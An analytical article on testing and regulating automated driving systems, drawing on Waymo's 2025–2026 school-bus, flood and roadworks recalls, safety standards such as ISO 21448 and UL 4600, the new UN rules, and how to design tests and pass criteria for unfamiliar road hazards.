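On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether a remedy had worked in 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's filing, in which the agency refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and states that most of those identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also look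 for the causes of the later incidents.

Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*; Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

The two statements can both be true. NHTSA's statement covers incidents since November 2025, many of which may have happened before March. A car can also pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in the first known incident. The months since March also include the summer, when few school buses run. Still, eight months without a citation is some evidence of improvement, especially if the fleet kept driving near schools at busy times.

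The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though NHTSA says the majority happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six. Most would have happened after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to 5. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period. The public version of the filing does not give the total number of incidents.

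Some reports make the software fix look worse than the evidence does. Wilson writes that all 19 Austin incidents happened after the update, but Topka cited all 19 in an email sent only a week after Waymo finished installing it, and Waymo's list of citations begins in September. Until NHTSA finishes its inquiry, it is too early to conclude that the fix failed or that remote assistants caused the later incidents.

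### Floods, roadworks and hidden pedestrians

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road in San Antonio. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the car detected the flood, slowed down but kept driving, and was swept into a creek. The road had a 40 mph speed limit, according to *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (ABC7 News, 2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as cars slowing, but not stopping, for possibly impassable water on higher-speed roads.

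Better detection alone would not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the flood. TransFuser++ failed in a similar way at a blocked road in Fail2Drive. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall. In the meantime, WDBO reports, Waymo limited where its cars could drive in extreme weather. This in effect narrowed their operational design domain.

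Waymo recalled software again in July because its cars could enter freeway roadworks and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this could happen because the car fails to recognise the roadworks or because it gives too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Testers can check for the first problem by varying the cones and signs, but to check for the second they have to add another hazard beside roadworks that the car recognises.

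Power cuts are another example, since they can disable traffic lights. WDBO mentions criticism of how Waymo's cars behaved during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, but gives too little detail to establish what went wrong.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Even a perfect sensor may not detect a child behind an SUV, so investigators have to consider whether the car should already have been driving more slowly. A human driver might also have hit the child, so the collision alone does not show whether the car drove badly.

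Teoh and colleagues describe two worse cases from other developers, both of which led the companies to shut down their programmes. In 2018, an Uber development vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian. In 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged them and probably made their injuries worse. A test that ends at the first collision would miss harm caused by what the car does afterwards.

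### How common the failures are

Each of these cases proves that a failure can happen, which is enough reason to fix it and add it to the tests, but does not show how often it happens. If a fleet illegally passes 20 school buses in a year, its failure rate is 1% if it had 2,000 encounters with school buses and 0.01% if it had 200,000, and outsiders usually do not know the number of encounters.

The number of reported failures also depends on who is watching. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and the district reports violations to the police. A city without such cameras might have just as many incidents and report none. A new kind of failure may also seem to become more common after it is in the news, because more people are watching for it.

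Human drivers also broke the rule in Austin on 12 January, when five other vehicles passed the bus, so robotaxis were not the only danger to children there. That count doesn't establish which kind of driver passes buses more often. To find out, investigators would need to count every vehicle that met a stopped bus, including those that waited. They could get much of this information for human drivers from the bus cameras, and Waymo could search its driving logs for its own cars' encounters. This would make a matched comparison possible long before the first collision with a child.

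## What release decisions require of testing

Developers have to decide whether to release a policy long before crash records can show how safe it is. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who test automated driving systems about how they decide that they have tested enough (*In the Driver's Seat*). Each worked for a different company, and they were based in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium.

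### How nine practitioners decide

None of the nine described a single rule for deciding when to release a system. One compares results with requirements set before testing begins. Two use measures of performance and coverage, and one of them also described releasing a system in stages, each with a mileage target. Two rely partly on experience when the numbers are unclear, and two said that time and resources limit how much they test.

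The interviewees can keep adding scenarios from road recordings or generators, but none reported an established way to tell when the scenarios are comprehensive or realistic enough. They also had no general way to define "safe enough" or to reproduce intermittent failures.

Nine interviews are weak evidence about an industry. Seven of the nine people were contacts of the research team, and none was based in the United States, where Waymo operates. Even if they were a random sample, by the formula for repeated passes, up to 28% of companies could have a reliable method that none of the nine mentioned. But the finding is easier to believe because research on coverage has not produced such a method either.

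### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system cannot handle the situation. It divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they can lead to dangerous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers confirm that the system copes | Developers change the system, restrict its use or show that the risk is acceptable |
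| Unknown | Nobody needs to act | Developers search for these scenarios and estimate the risk from those they do not find |

In the process Betschinske and colleagues describe, developers identify dangerous behaviour, look for conditions that trigger it, and improve the system. They then test the known hazardous scenarios, and use exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests to look for unknown ones. Before release they have to argue that the residual risk is acceptable, and after release they have to check whether their estimate was right.

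The standard leaves developers to choose and justify a level of acceptable risk. One option is a positive risk balance, meaning the system prevents more harm than it causes. Others are to match a comparable existing system or to reduce risk as far as reasonably possible.

Betschinske and colleagues use automatic emergency braking to show how such a principle becomes a test target. The dangerous behaviour is braking for no reason, which could cause a rear-end collision. In the standard's example, this must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If all the vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the benchmark is

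B = M / A.

If M is 500 billion km and A is 250,000, then B is 2 million km. A safety factor of two raises the target to one unintended braking per 4 million km. As in the calculation for fatal crashes, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three times that distance, or 12 million km, without an event. The developer has to repeat the exercise for every other kind of dangerous behaviour.

For higher levels of automation, the same method gives distances too long to drive in practice. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that for level 3, about as much road testing as for current level 2 systems "seems appropriate". That amount is practical, but it does not follow from the risk calculation. Level 3 would seem to call for more evidence, because nobody has to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes.

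### Safety cases and their indicators

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on such a case. It lists topics that the argument must address and requires independent assessment, but it does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles.

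UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a developer might claim that the car nearly always starts braking at least 40 metres before a stationary obstacle. The indicator would be the share of encounters in which the car started braking less than 40 metres away. If that share exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

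An indicator such as late braking helps with situations that nobody listed, because it applies whatever the obstacle was. But an indicator detects only the kind of trouble it measures. Tracking late braking would not reveal that cars were getting stuck in wet concrete, for instance, if the software never registered the concrete as an obstacle. One of the nine interviewees used diagrams to organise safety arguments but still found it difficult to settle the top-level claim that the system is safe enough.

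### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation voted for two identical sets of rules for automated driving systems (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One, UN Regulation 185, is for members of a 1958 agreement, who recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating the regulation into national law, but a country that decides it cannot do so only has to explain why.

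Regulation 185 is not yet in force and will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote, which is too early for the treaty procedure.

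Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, meaning a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks. They will also have to submit a safety case with evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads, and show that their simulators are credible. After release, they will have to monitor the cars and report serious events. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that regulators will audit each manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

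An older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, similarly requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety in an audit, "in particular for conditions not tested" in the listed trials, according to the text on the legal database Lexploria.

The new rules leave a lot to judgement. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the January draft contains no quantitative performance requirements. The system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. However, proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lets manufacturers explain how they define that driver and does not presume that any one approach is better.

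This flexibility is hard to avoid because a fixed list of tests would miss situations that nobody listed. But two authorities could accept quite different evidence, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient decision would also count in the other countries.

Even the definition of a road user is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* describes a proposal to include animals, which led some experts to ask whether cars would then have to respond to insects. A UN working group is due to discuss safety cases and in-service monitoring in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to an agenda on GlobalAutoRegs.

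### Europe, the United States and China

The EU already has binding rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from March 2026. An authority has to approve a fully automated vehicle before anyone can sell it. The regulation includes performance requirements and tests, but according to its introduction on EUR-Lex, these are not enough for such complex systems. Manufacturers also have to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime, though what counts as unreasonable is a matter of judgement.

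In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of May 2026 no federal safety rule covered automated driving systems specifically. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is easier to achieve with a limit on braking distance than with a requirement for a safety case. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, as it did over the school buses, but only after the cars are on the road.

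China is drafting mandatory standards for levels 3 and 4 that build on the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

### Unfamiliar input and how to detect it

Testers need kinds of situations that the developers have not used for training or tuning, so that they can test how a policy behaves when its input is unfamiliar. A separate team can choose these and keep them secret. Many systems also need a monitor that detects unfamiliar input and triggers the fallback. The monitor might measure how far the input lies from the training data, or how much the outputs of several versions of the policy differ.

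A monitor can make two errors. It can miss an unfamiliar situation, or it can give a false alarm in a familiar one. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 situations are unfamiliar, and compare two settings of the same monitor:

| Setting | Unfamiliar situations caught | Familiar situations flagged | Missed per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 1% | 0.4 | 10 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 1 |

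With the sensitive setting, nearly three quarters of the alarms are false, because familiar situations are so much more common. The better setting depends on how dangerous it is to stop. Suppose one in 1,000 missed situations and one in 10,000 stops end in a crash. The sensitive setting then leads to about 1.8 crashes per million situations and the strict one to about 1.9. If only one stop in 100,000 ends in a crash, the figures are about 0.5 and 1.6, so the sensitive setting has a much larger advantage when stopping is safer.

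Error rates also need a unit. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of them gives 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring five flagged images in a row would remove many of these, but collecting five images takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar input can raise alarms when there is no danger and miss dangerous input that looks ordinary. In the simulator experiments, some policies failed at roadworks because a familiar sign or cone was missing, which a monitor that checks for odd objects could easily overlook. Testers should therefore also measure how many of the policy's failures the monitor flags early enough for the car to stop.

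### Testing the fallback

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a software company's summary of the UN rules, distinguishes systems that ask a person to take over from systems that don't need anyone to. A system that relies on a person must check that they are ready and bring the car to a safe state if they do not respond. Tests of these systems should include cases where the person is asleep, has moved out of reach of the controls, or takes the wheel and steers the wrong way.

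Stopping creates hazards of its own. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and stopping on a level crossing or outside a fire station endangers people in other ways. Testers need to trigger the fallback in such places and continue the test after the car has stopped or hit something, since it may move off again.

Remote assistants also need testing, because they can be wrong or too busy. One was wrong about a school bus. If 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and each request takes a minute, about 17 assistants will be busy on average. If a power cut disables the traffic lights and every car requests help once every five minutes, the fleet will need about 200 assistants, and a test with one car would not reveal the shortage.

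### Retesting after every change

A retrained policy can fail in places where the old one did not, even if its average score improves. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 80. If only 30 scenarios fail under both versions, the update fixed 70 failures and introduced 50. Developers should repeat the runs to remove any of those 50 that were due to chance, then examine all the rest.

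The tests also have to cover the software as it runs in the car. One interviewee told Song and colleagues that models can behave differently after engineers compress them for a vehicle's smaller computer. Because developers tune each version until it passes the old scenarios, every release also needs new ones.

Repeating every road test after every small update would be very expensive, so developers need a rule for how much to repeat. A status report on GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the UN group's topics. A cautious developer would base the rule on measured changes in behaviour, not on how much code changed. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change in how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, which few people would have expected to affect stopping for children.

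### From an incident to a test

After an incident, developers should first reproduce it in a reconstruction with the software that was in the car. If that version does not fail, the reconstruction probably lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new version proves little. Next, they should vary the speeds, distances and objects to make sure the fix works beyond the original case. They should then keep all these variations as permanent tests and count how often the fleet meets the situation. Without that count, nobody can tell whether a later fall in incidents is due to the fix or to the situation arising less often.

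The UN rules require cars to record safety-relevant data, which should help. But one interviewee described trouble getting complete logs from cars in other regions, partly because of limits on moving data across borders.

### A blocked road, from test design to pass criterion

Several policies that drove well on ordinary simulated routes failed when something unfamiliar blocked the whole road. A developer could test for this by placing a fallen tree across both lanes of a 50 km/h street, after checking that the training data contain no fallen trees.

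A careful driver should be able to pass the test. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 39 metres to stop. If a tree blocking the road is visible from 60 metres, no run requires an emergency stop. The tester varies the approach speed, the light, the wetness of the road, the size of the tree and the distance to a following car, and also runs three comparisons: a tree that leaves room to pass, a parked lorry that blocks the road, and a lorry that leaves room. If the policy stops for the blocking lorry but not for the blocking tree, it has a problem with unfamiliar objects. If it stops for neither, it has not learned to stop at a blocked road.

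The car passes a run with the blocking tree if it does all of the following:

- It stops at least 2 metres before the tree, without braking so hard that the following car hits it.
- It stays on the road and off the pavement.
- It switches on its hazard lights and asks for help within 10 seconds.
- It does not drive into the tree, even if the remote assistant wrongly answers that the road is clear.

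A run fails if the monitor raises an alarm but the car keeps moving, as Waymo's did at the flooded road in San Antonio. A car that stops without an alarm passes, but the tester should record the missed alarm.

The number of test runs needed depends on the risk that the developer will accept. Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar blockage once in 100,000 km, and the developer allows one collision from this cause in 100 million km. The policy can then fail in at most one of every 1,000 encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 simulated runs without a failure. If such blockages are ten times as common, it takes about 30,000.

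The simulated runs count as evidence only if the simulator is accurate enough. The tester could run 60 trials on a track with a soft artificial tree, using six cars for two days each, and compare the stopping positions with the simulated ones. On their own, 60 passes would rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

Even 3,000 passes show only that the policy stops for fallen trees. To test whether it stops for blocked roads in general, the tester needs other objects that the developers do not know about, such as collapsed scaffolding or a spilled load of pipes. If the policy stops for all 20 such objects in a test, and they are a fair sample, it probably fails for less than 14% of the kinds of object that can block a road. That result is much weaker but closer to what the developers need to know. Once the developers have seen these 20 objects, the tester needs different ones for the next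 release.

### Is parity with human drivers enough?

One possible acceptance criterion is statistical parity, meaning that the fleet causes no more harm per mile than human drivers on the same roads. It counts every injury equally, whatever caused it. Its supporters can also argue that delay causes harm. At the rates in Waymo's own figures, human drivers would have about 31 more injury crashes than its cars over 10 million miles. Suspending the service over a fault that has hurt nobody could therefore lead to more injuries, if people made the same journeys in ordinary cars.

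Critics of parity want additional requirements, such as no repeated avoidable failures. A fleet could have far fewer crashes on average than human drivers and still endanger one group, such as children near school buses. A software fault is also present in every car at once, and its developer can usually fix it. Once a failure has happened, a repeat is reasonably foreseeable. Regulation 157 already has a requirement of this kind, that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

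Relying on parity alone also has a practical problem. A developer cannot show parity for deaths before release, because the fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles. But the developer can check before every release whether the car still fails in a situation where it failed before.

The added requirement is difficult to apply because it depends on deciding when two failures are the same. If "failing to give way" counts as one kind of failure, no large fleet could comply. But if passing a school bus in the rain counts as different from passing one in sunshine, almost nothing is a repeat. Developers and regulators would have to agree in advance on the categories and on a deadline for each fix.

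The two criteria conflict less if a repeated failure leads to a narrow restriction instead of a full suspension. Keeping robotaxis off school-bus routes while children are travelling would remove most of the danger from that fault and reduce the miles driven relatively little. Austin's school district asked for something close to this in 2025, but Waymo refused.
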